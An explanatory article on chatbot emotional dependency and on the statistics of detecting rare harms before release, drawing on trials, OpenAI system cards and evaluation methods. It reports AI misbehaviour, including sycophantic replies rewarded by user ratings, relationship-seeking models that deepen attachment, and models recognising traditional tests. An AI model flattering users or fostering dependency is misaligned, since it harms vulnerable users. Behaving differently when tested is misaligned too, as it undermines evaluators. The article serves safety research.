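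Morrin and colleagues add that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and someone with disorganised and alarming thoughts may pose no danger. They therefore want researchers to ask people after a conversation how strongly they want to continue, and then to track their sleep and behaviour. They argue from clinical experience and published cases, so their article doesn't establish how often chatbots cause such harm.

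Users' own accounts include some of what transcripts omit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They used language models to help sort the posts into themes. The largest group, difficulties with self-control, made up 38.57 per cent of the posts in their breakdown and included dependency, relapse, attempts to recover and damage to mental health.

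One person had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot. Some users described grief when an update changed their companion's behaviour. Others deleted their apps and tried to rebuild their routines through exercise and time with people. A tester who read just the last chat before someone quit might see only that the user had stopped replying.

The 38.57 per cent figure doesn't estimate how common dependency is among chatbot users. People go to a forum about chatbot addiction because they think they have a problem, and those who quit quietly or never had difficulties are less likely to post. But testers can learn from the accounts what to ask about, including failed attempts to stop.

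### When is attachment unhealthy?

Researchers who study how people use computer advice have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether a person accepts a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional support has no equivalent of a wrong answer, and that nobody can say how many comforting conversations are too many.

They therefore define overreliance by its character, as reliance that grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's ability to decide for himself. Under this definition, a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening but still sees her friends may be fine, while a student who talks to it half as often but uses it to avoid everyone he knows may be overreliant. The same warm reply could therefore suit the widow and harm the student.

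There is a serious case against treating all attachment as harm. Nguyen and colleagues argue that intimacy with or affection for an AI can be meaningful without damaging a person's wellbeing or independence. They cite research in which some users credited AI companions with easing their loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Zhu and colleagues warn against pathologising users, who often resist being treated as irrational even while they describe distress. A developer that trained its model to discourage every sign of affection might take comfort away from many people who were in no danger.

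Specialists disagree about how much emotional reliance on chatbots is acceptable. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a workshop they held with 13 researchers in 2025. Slightly more than half of those who answered thought that emotional reliance on AI continued an older pattern seen with social media and games. Others thought that chatbots' ability to adapt to users and return their feelings made it different. Some wanted developers to curb human-like behaviour and flattery, while others thought users should be free to choose an emotionally responsive chatbot.

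Clinicians also disagree about individual replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from OpenAI's models to serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time across mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. OpenAI called this fair agreement.

These percentages include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it when there are two raters, much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

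κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If each clinician approves half the replies, pₑ is 0.5, and OpenAI's range gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approves 80 per cent, chance alone produces agreement 68 per cent of the time, and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI's post doesn't give the approval rate, so we can't tell how far the experts' agreement exceeded chance.

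The clinicians may have disagreed because one pictured someone like the widow and another someone like the student, and both could be right about the person they had in mind. But if a judge model copied one clinician perfectly, its ratings would still differ from another's on about a quarter of the replies. So a small difference between two models' scores could depend on which clinician's judgement the developer had adopted.

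### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Some researchers have followed users directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person personal, non-personal or open conversation topics.

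Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and covered how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The average was only 1.45 after the first week, so most people showed little sign of dependence.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their initial scores. But the trial can't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

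Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the time of year.

The comparison between text and voice is the most relevant to testing. At equal amounts of daily use, people in the text group ended up more emotionally dependent than those in either voice group, by 0.07 points compared with the neutral voice and 0.11 compared with the engaging one. But a test of the chatbot's replies might well have ranked the text version as the safest. Automated classifiers found empathy in an average of 47 per cent of its messages, against 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one, and it reminded people of the value of human connection more often.

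These differences are small, and the better replies may not have caused them. Typing is more private than speaking aloud, so people may have disclosed more when they typed. The researchers also adjusted for daily use, which the type of chatbot affected. People spent about six minutes a day talking to the engaging voice and about four minutes typing. Still, the results give developers good reason not to assume that more supportive replies lead to less dependence.

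People assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who could discuss anything. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. A tester who looked only at personal conversations could therefore miss a user who asks a chatbot to make every decision for him.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), ran classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Adler later used the same classifiers on Allan Brooks's transcripts. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs, while most used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way. In a survey with 4,076 responses, heavy users of the voice mode were slightly more likely than other voice users to regard ChatGPT as a friend,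 but only a minority of each group did.

Phang and colleagues could observe real use on a larger scale than any trial could, but their findings were correlations, and users chose whether to answer the survey. Neither the survey nor the classifiers recorded how people would have spent their evenings without ChatGPT.

### A model designed to seek a relationship

To find out what a model's own behaviour causes, researchers have to vary it while keeping other things the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama 3.1 70B. They identified a direction in its activations that corresponded to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then changed the model by adding a multiple of that direction:

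h ← h + λv

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model sought a relationship strongly, at λ = 0 it behaved normally, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers made five versions.

They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier chats. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models with those who had relationship-avoiding ones. Scores are on scales from 0 to 100, except the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

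| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpfulness, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 SD |
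| Social health after the month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour increases attachment. The behaviour became less appealing over the month, but people grew sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues relate this to addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. For example, a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them.

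Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0 per cent of participants, a pattern the researchers regarded as a signal of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one. When people also discussed emotional subjects, the estimate rose to one more in every 11.

These figures don't mean 23 per cent of users become dependent in the ordinary sense. The group includes people who used the colder models, and some of them may only have felt a little sadder about losing something they used every day. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants knew their daily access was about to end.

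On average, the relationship-seeking models neither improved nor damaged people's health. The 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which rules out a large average effect over four weeks. But a few people could still have been seriously harmed. If one participant in 200 had declined by 2 SD and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.01 SD.

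People who discussed emotional subjects with a model for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in another study, who talked to the model only once, suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones made no difference. This explanation is less certain because the researchers didn't randomise people between the two studies.

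At the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, participants could choose to say goodbye to their model. Among those who did, 15.8 per cent of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent of people with the other versions. A developer therefore can't assume that making a model less friendly will always protect its users.

### A year with a companion

Four weeks may be too short for someone to lose a friend. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured how much the chatbot was part of users' daily lives, whether users turned to it for companionship and how much they told it about themselves.

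Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing, and they also spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of the association was explained by this reduced contact by multiplying two associations. People one SD above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each additional SD of time with others was associated with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. The product is a small difference, about 0.02 SD lower wellbeing.

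The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. A man may have stopped seeing his friends because he spent his evenings on Character.AI, or he may have started using it because his friends had moved away. The researchers adjusted for people's wellbeing from the year before, but two surveys can't fully separate these explanations.

They also lost touch with 62.9 per cent of the original participants, often because those people had left the website that recruited them. Heavier users were less likely to return. A statistical correction accounted for some of the differences between those who stayed and those who left, but couldn't show what happened to the people who left.

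Another trial gives some reason to doubt that AI companions are addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day experiment that assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games each day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a harm that affects one user in several hundred. But their result shows why it helps to compare a chatbot with another pleasant daily activity before blaming the chatbot for a habit.

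The evidence that a model's behaviour can increase attachment is much stronger than the evidence that it causes loneliness or the loss of friends. Heavy use and poor wellbeing often occur together, but the best randomised research found no average harm over a month.

### When dependency looks like success

Suppose 1,000 people in an A/B test normally use a chatbot for ten minutes a day. With the new model, 950 of them still use it for ten minutes, but 50 begin using it for two hours. Average use rises by 55 per cent, from 10 to 15.5 minutes. The developer might conclude that people find the model more useful, although the whole increase comes from 5 per cent of them.

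The 50 heavy users may give the chatbot excellent ratings, and some may have good reasons for using it so much. One could be writing a novel, while another may have stopped going out. The developer would have to find out what each of them was using it for and what they had given up.

Short tests also favour warm models. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found relationship-seeking models more engaging, but this advantage shrank by 62 per cent between the first conversation and the twentieth. A company that collected ratings only after single conversations would overestimate how much people like such a model in the long run. It could then train the next version to be even warmer, much as OpenAI's reward for thumbs-up ratings may have encouraged flattery in April 2025.

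Kirk and colleagues found that moderate relationship-seeking, at λ = 0.5, produced the most engagement and attachment. They also had a judge model rate relationship-seeking in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. It increased over those years, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. We would expect this trend if developers selected models by short-term approval, but it doesn't prove that they did.

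Flattery creates a similar incentive. Platformer's columnist describes a Stanford study in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots. People who received flattering replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also trusted those chatbots more and were more likely to say they would ask them for advice again. Replies that make people less willing to repair a relationship could therefore improve a chatbot's ratings.

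This can happen even if a company doesn't want dependent users. The researchers at Cheong and colleagues' workshop thought that high engagement could be a deliberate commercial aim or a side effect of making a chatbot helpful and coherent. But a company that makes money from regular use has less reason to investigate when use goes up. The columnist expects some companies to start seeing emotional dependence as evidence that their product is working.

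Zhang and colleagues recommend judging companion chatbots partly by whether they support users' relationships with other people, rather than by how long or how often people use them. A developer could ask people in a long trial how often they had seen friends that week. The answers would be harder to collect than usage data, which the product records automatically, but they might show that the more popular model was worse to release.

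Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hope to study how attachment develops without exposing people to harm. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that they are looking particularly at general-purpose chatbots, which people may begin to use for emotional support within a few days without meaning to. Private conversations are hard to obtain, so the team is reading court documents about alleged harms to see how those relationships developed. These documents describe cases that ended badly, so researchers can't use them to learn how many similar relationships did not.

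The team is also exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which developers might eventually use to test models before release. A researcher could make one simulated man lonelier than another, or vary the chatbot's warmth, and observe how the man's messages change. But the simulated man has no real relationships, so he stops answering his brother's calls only if the language model playing him writes that he did.

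## Can a small sample before release reveal a rare harm?

Testers can recognise a harmful reply only if they come across one, and most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with loneliness or delusion. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

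ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent was 1.2 million people. Platformer used the same arithmetic to estimate that 560,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo reported that people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 0.01 per cent of messages was 1.8 million. Yet a tester who read 1,000 random messages would have about a 74 per cent chance of finding none that showed heightened attachment.

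### Why the estimates are uncertain

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. The same person can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. The figures cover a single week, and more people will show such signs at some point in a year.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a detector has 99 per cent sensitivity (its true positive rate) and 99 per cent specificity, so its false positive rate is 1 per cent. In a million messages, 300 show heightened attachment, and the detector flags 297 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,700, or 9,997 messages, which is about 34 false alarms for each correct one.

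A second detector with the same accuracy could check the flagged messages, which would leave 294 true alarms and about 100 false ones. This works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. Two language models that both flag messages too readily when they contain the word "love" would mostly raise the same false alarms.

A developer who only wants to know how common the messages are can correct for the errors by rearranging the earlier formula for judge models:

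α = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where r is the share of messages the detector flags and α is the true share. In the example, r is 1.03 per cent, and the formula correctly gives 0.03 per cent. But the developer has to know the false positive rate very precisely. If he thinks it is 0.98 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the formula gives 0.05 per cent. If he thinks it is 1.03 per cent, the answer falls slightly below zero, which is impossible.

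OpenAI compares its situation to screening for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Its post doesn't give the detectors' error rates, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error for the 0.15 per cent. The figure is safest to read as a rough indication of scale.

### What 1,000 clean conversations rule out

If a developer tests 1,000 conversations and finds no failures, the model may never fail, or it may fail too rarely for the sample to include a case. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the tests are independent and p is the true failure rate. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

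(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand conversations without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, a rate just below that would mean almost 2.4 million failures a week.

Measured failure rates are well below this bound. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model flagged 32.1 of every 100,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking in real use for encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a 73 per cent chance of containing none. A tester would need more than 9,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and one failure wouldn't show whether the new model was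 worse than the old one.

### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test is a more direct way to answer that question because it compares the two models in real use. But if a developer gives the new model to 100,000 people, OpenAI's estimate implies that only about 150 will show heightened attachment in a given week.

Let's say that 10 per cent of such people receive a bad reply from the old model and 13 per cent from the new one. Across all 1.2 million people with heightened attachment, the new model would give bad replies to 36,000 more people a week. But with 150 such people in each group, the developer would be comparing about 15 people with about 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is approximately

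(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attached users. Here it gives 3 points plus or minus 7, so the new model could be 4 points better or 10 points worse.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the developer would need about 1,770 attached users for each model, which means about 1.2 million users in each group. By then, many people would have used a model that might be worse for them.

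### The release of GPT-5.1

OpenAI had to make this kind of decision in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1 Instant, the more conversational version, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which took longer to reason about hard questions. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports offline tests and early results from A/B tests.

The offline tests came from the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's collection of hard cases. The conversations were typically very long and contained bad replies from earlier models. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies for each version and for the GPT-5 model it replaced.

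| Subject and version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 98.6 | 94.5 | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 81.2 | 78.5 | Better, high confidence |
| Mental health, Instant | 94.4 | 88.3 | Better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 46.6 | 68.4 | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI called the declines in emotional reliance scores slight, but Instant's failure rate on these hard cases rose about fourfold, from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. The addendum doesn't give the number of conversations. If there were about 1,000, as in the company's October test of emotional reliance, chance would be very unlikely to explain Instant's decline but could plausibly explain Thinking's.

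The A/B results were inconclusive. OpenAI said they had "wide error bars" because bad replies were extremely rare and the tests were relatively small. In two of the four comparisons, the offline and A/B results pointed in opposite directions. They could both be right, since a model can get worse at rescuing long conversations that have already gone wrong while improving in ordinary ones.

OpenAI released both versions and said it was further investigating their performance on emotional reliance. It had some grounds for releasing them, because Instant still did much better on the same hard cases than the August version of GPT-5 Instant, which had scored 68.8 per cent, and the evidence of harm in real use was weak.

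Six months before the addendum, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI had promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when it could measure them only roughly. But the addendum gives no score below which OpenAI would have stopped the release. Without such a threshold, a company can go ahead with a release and investigate almost any uncertain decline later.

### Why 200 replies may count as 22

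The calculations so far assume that each test is independent. This is reasonable for conversations with different people, but not for replies within one conversation, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, grouped those in which a chatbot might distort a user's view of reality. In most of the groups, the potential for distortion grew as conversations went on, and users commonly sought the chatbot's validation and built on it.

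Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how much consecutive turns resemble each other in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots. The measure is lag-1 autocorrelation, written ρ, which is the correlation between a score at one turn and the same score at the next. A value of 0 means that one turn doesn't help to predict the next, and a value near 1 means that the score barely changes between turns. The number of independent observations is roughly

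n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When the correlation between consecutive turns (ρ) is 0.8, 200 turns provide only as much information as about 22 independent ones, and 30 turns as much as about 3. In Schessl's worked example, a link between a score and manipulative replies looks significant over 200 turns, with a p-value of 0.034. After correcting for the correlation, the p-value is 0.51, so the data provide almost no evidence for the link.

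Across Schessl's whole set of conversations, 81 such links looked significant under the usual method, but 34 of them (42 per cent) failed the correction. Links that passed the correction reappeared 57 per cent of the time in conversations that Schessl had set aside, compared with 30 per cent for links that failed.

Schessl doesn't present the 42 per cent as a general rate. The value of ρ ranged from 0.06 to 0.93 depending on what the score measured, and all the conversations came from five people. The method also treats conversations by the same person as independent, so it may still overstate the evidence.

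Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in five conversations of 200 turns each and finds no fault in any of the 1,000 replies. If the correlation between replies in the same conversation (ρ) is 0.04, they count as about 111 independent observations, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to roughly 2.7 per cent. If a fault usually affects a whole conversation, the developer has only about five observations. At the same confidence level, five clean conversations can't rule out that 45 per cent of such conversations go wrong.

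### The cost of testing hard cases

A developer can collect rare, difficult conversations and test the model on them rather than wait for them to appear in a random sample. If the model fails in 5 per cent of these cases, testing 1,000 of them will produce about 50 failures, enough to compare models and study what went wrong. A random sample would need about 156,000 replies to produce as many failures at the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4.

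The cost is that the score no longer estimates how often the model fails in real use. The overall failure rate is

f = h × f_hard + (1 − h) × f_ordinary

where h is the share of conversations that resemble the hard cases. Suppose that h is 0.01 per cent and the model fails in 5 per cent of hard conversations and 0.03 per cent of ordinary ones. The overall rate is 0.0305 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from ordinary conversations. The developer could eliminate every failure on the hard cases and users would hardly notice.

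Hard-case tests can also mispredict whether a problem is growing. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared the company's tests with later measurements of real use for nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content. In 13 comparisons between successive models, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard-case tests predicted the direction of the change in only seven. In three of the six misses, the tests had found no failures in either model. Emotional reliance wasn't among these kinds of content, so its hard-case test may do better or worse.

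### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues used a different method called deployment simulation. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then used a judge model to look for failures. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the share of replies that failed is a direct estimate of how often the model will fail after release.

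This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the same 13 comparisons. It also makes testing harder for a model to detect. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5 per cent of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional evaluations.

The actual rate of emotional reliance failures was about three times the forecast. Before looking at data from real use of GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 10.6 failures per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than the 12.6 they had measured for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 32.1. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been a little closer. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, their forecasts weren't significantly better than that assumption, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

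The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they expect they can reduce. But the sample size also limits what they can find. They wanted at least ten examples of a new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations to be almost sure of finding it. A problem has to produce 20 examples on average before ten are nearly guaranteed, so they could expect to find only problems that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies.

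OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, says the method can't be expected to measure known problems that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

The replay also stops after one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the researchers were forecasting faults that a judge could find in a single reply, so this doesn't show that one turn is enough to forecast harm that builds up. If a new model made users a little more dependent each evening, the replayed conversations wouldn't show it, because the users in them had been talking to the old model.

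Outside researchers can do something similar with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data. WildChat conversations are mostly short, so they are less useful for studying long ones.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Other researchers try to learn more from each test message. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a message's elicitation probability as the share of a model's replies to it that show an unwanted behaviour. Two messages can both pass a single test even if this probability is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

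Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities often rise in a regular way as the number of messages grows:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one message in n exceeds, and C and k are constants. The researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest messages in a small test, then use the formula to predict the risk for a much larger number of messages.

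For example, a developer might find that Q is 1 in a million for n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in messages multiplies it by two-thirds. The formula then predicts a Q of about 1 in 460 for 10,000 messages and 1 in 60 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 messages would get a bad reply about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the riskiest of the 1,000 messages tested.

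In the experiments on misuse, the researchers used 900 messages to forecast the risk for 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Such a forecast is more useful than assuming that a clean test means no risk, but it is too imprecise to detect a change like the one in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4.

The method assumes that test messages come from the same distribution as those users will send, that the most dangerous messages follow the same pattern as the rest of the tail, and that people don't adapt their messages to the model's replies. Much of the study tested separate requests for chemical instructions, which fit the last assumption. Long conversations fit it poorly because each message responds to the one before. The forecasts also depend on only ten messages, so an unlucky test set can distort them.

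Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make bad replies more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. They shift a model's activations to create an unsafe version, collect its replies to a message and estimate the original model's risk as

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of replies and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge marks reply xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model would write that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the unsafe one with probability q(xᵢ). A harmful reply that is 500 times as likely to come from the unsafe version therefore counts as only 1/500 of a failure.

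With 500 replies, this method could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas an ordinary sample of that size would contain no failures about 95 per cent of the time. The method also needed fewer samples to estimate sycophancy, though Angell and colleagues tested this on only two small models with 20 leading questions. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial chatbots rarely have.

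Rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could raise or lower the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Even an accurate estimate for one message therefore predicts poorly how the model will respond to a thousand people who word the same request differently.

Researchers have studied rarer events by choosing simpler ones. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs of small models that were too rare to find by random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The event it studies is a particular token being the model's most likely next token, which a program can check without a judge.

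Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to long conversations by adding a simulated user. The corrections for each turn would then be multiplied together. If the unsafe version were three times as likely as the original to write each of 30 replies, the conversation would count for about one 200-trillionth of a failure. A few conversations with much larger weights could determine almost the entire estimate. The result would also depend on how the simulated user reacted to each reply, so a developer would first have to show that real people react similarly.

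## Do the newer tests close the gap?

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for its future models. Outside researchers have since published tests in which a user becomes attached, deluded or suicidal over the course of a conversation. These tests catch harmful replies that a single message would not bring out. But most of the simulated conversations end within 16 exchanges, and the tests still grade only what the chatbot writes.

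### One update, three measurements

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and measured the effect on emotional reliance in three ways. It reported that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent on an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, which means unacceptable replies fell by 95 per cent. The other two measurements showed smaller reductions.

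| Conversations | Earlier model | Who judged the replies | Fall in bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | GPT-5, August version | A language model | 95% |
| Real ChatGPT use | GPT-5, August version | OpenAI, by its own guidelines | About 80% |
| Hard cases (507 replies) | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model, the new model had less room to improve on it. OpenAI didn't report how the two older models compared or the clinicians' starting rate for GPT-4o, so their 42 per cent reduction could be a fall from 50 to 29 per cent of replies or from 10 to 5.8 per cent.

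The automated grader and the clinicians also applied different standards. The grader checked whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment, while the clinicians judged whether the reply was desirable. A psychiatrist can find a reply unhelpful even if it complies with the policy.

OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, and used them both to teach the model and to track its performance. A model that has learned to follow a guide should do well when a grader applies the same guide. The clinicians could consider things the guides left out, but they weren't complete outsiders. They came from a group of more than 170 who helped with the research, some of whom had written ideal replies or advised on the approach.

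Disagreement among the clinicians probably shrank their figure as well. If each clinician misjudges a proportion e of replies at random, two of them agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

An e of 14 per cent gives 76 per cent agreement, which is within the range OpenAI reported. The share of replies that a clinician marks as bad is then

b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e

where b is the true share. If an update cut b from 50 to 5 per cent, the clinicians would report a fall from 50 to about 18 per cent. A true reduction of 90 per cent would look like one of 65 per cent. This treats every disagreement as a mistake, although two clinicians may simply have different patients in mind.

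The automated test has the opposite bias because it consists of cases that earlier models had handled badly, as does OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. But the choice of cases is unlikely to explain all of the 47-point rise, since OpenAI also estimated a large improvement in ordinary use.

The other scores suggest that OpenAI improved what it had begun to measure. The score for mental health, the other new category, rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent. Among the 11 older categories, such as threats and personal data, the largest rise was 12.5 points, and one score fell slightly. So a developer can improve these replies quickly once it tests for them, though later models can do worse, as GPT-5.1 did by a small amount the following month.

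### When no single message reveals the danger

In the same October post, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its published chart covers conversations in which the user asks for instructions. These conversations are longer than those in the older tests, but they still contain a request that the model should refuse.

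OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra better reflect how harm can build up over several messages. They cover self-harm and violence, and typically no single message reveals what the user may be planning. For example, a man might ask whether his medicine is dangerous with alcohol, mention that a neighbour has taken his dog, and then ask for help with a letter to his daughter. Each message has an innocent explanation, so the model has to detect the possible risk from all of them together and try to calm the situation.

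OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from different conversations. This matters because the man could have mentioned the dog in another chat last week. The company says Astra improved significantly on every set.

These tests address a weakness of grading replies one at a time. But they all measure whether the model detects a dangerous intention that the user may already have. A model could do this very well and still fail to detect that a lonely user now talks to nobody else.

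For users under 18, OpenAI tests emotional reliance separately and applies stricter rules. Astra scored higher than its predecessor in all six categories of the teenage tests, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Under the rules, Astra should not take part in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships, and it should not encourage an exclusive relationship with a user of any age. A chatbot could obey all these rules and still become a teenager's only company.

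### Five tests from outside the companies

Each developer chooses its own conversations and graders, so their scores can't be compared. Outside researchers have begun to test several companies' models with the same conversations, or at least the same kinds of user.

*DelusionEval* uses 589 excerpts, each of up to 20 messages, from the real chats of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. For each user message, the model under test received the conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. A judge model then checked the reply for any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

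In the other four tests, a language model plays the user. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests attachment with four characters, including a computer science student whose roommate has moved out and a widowed engineer. Each character starts with an ordinary message, such as a question about homework, then begins to treat the chatbot as human, grow fond of it or depend on it for decisions. Some conversations combine all three behaviours, and control conversations have none. Two judge models score every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the behaviour.

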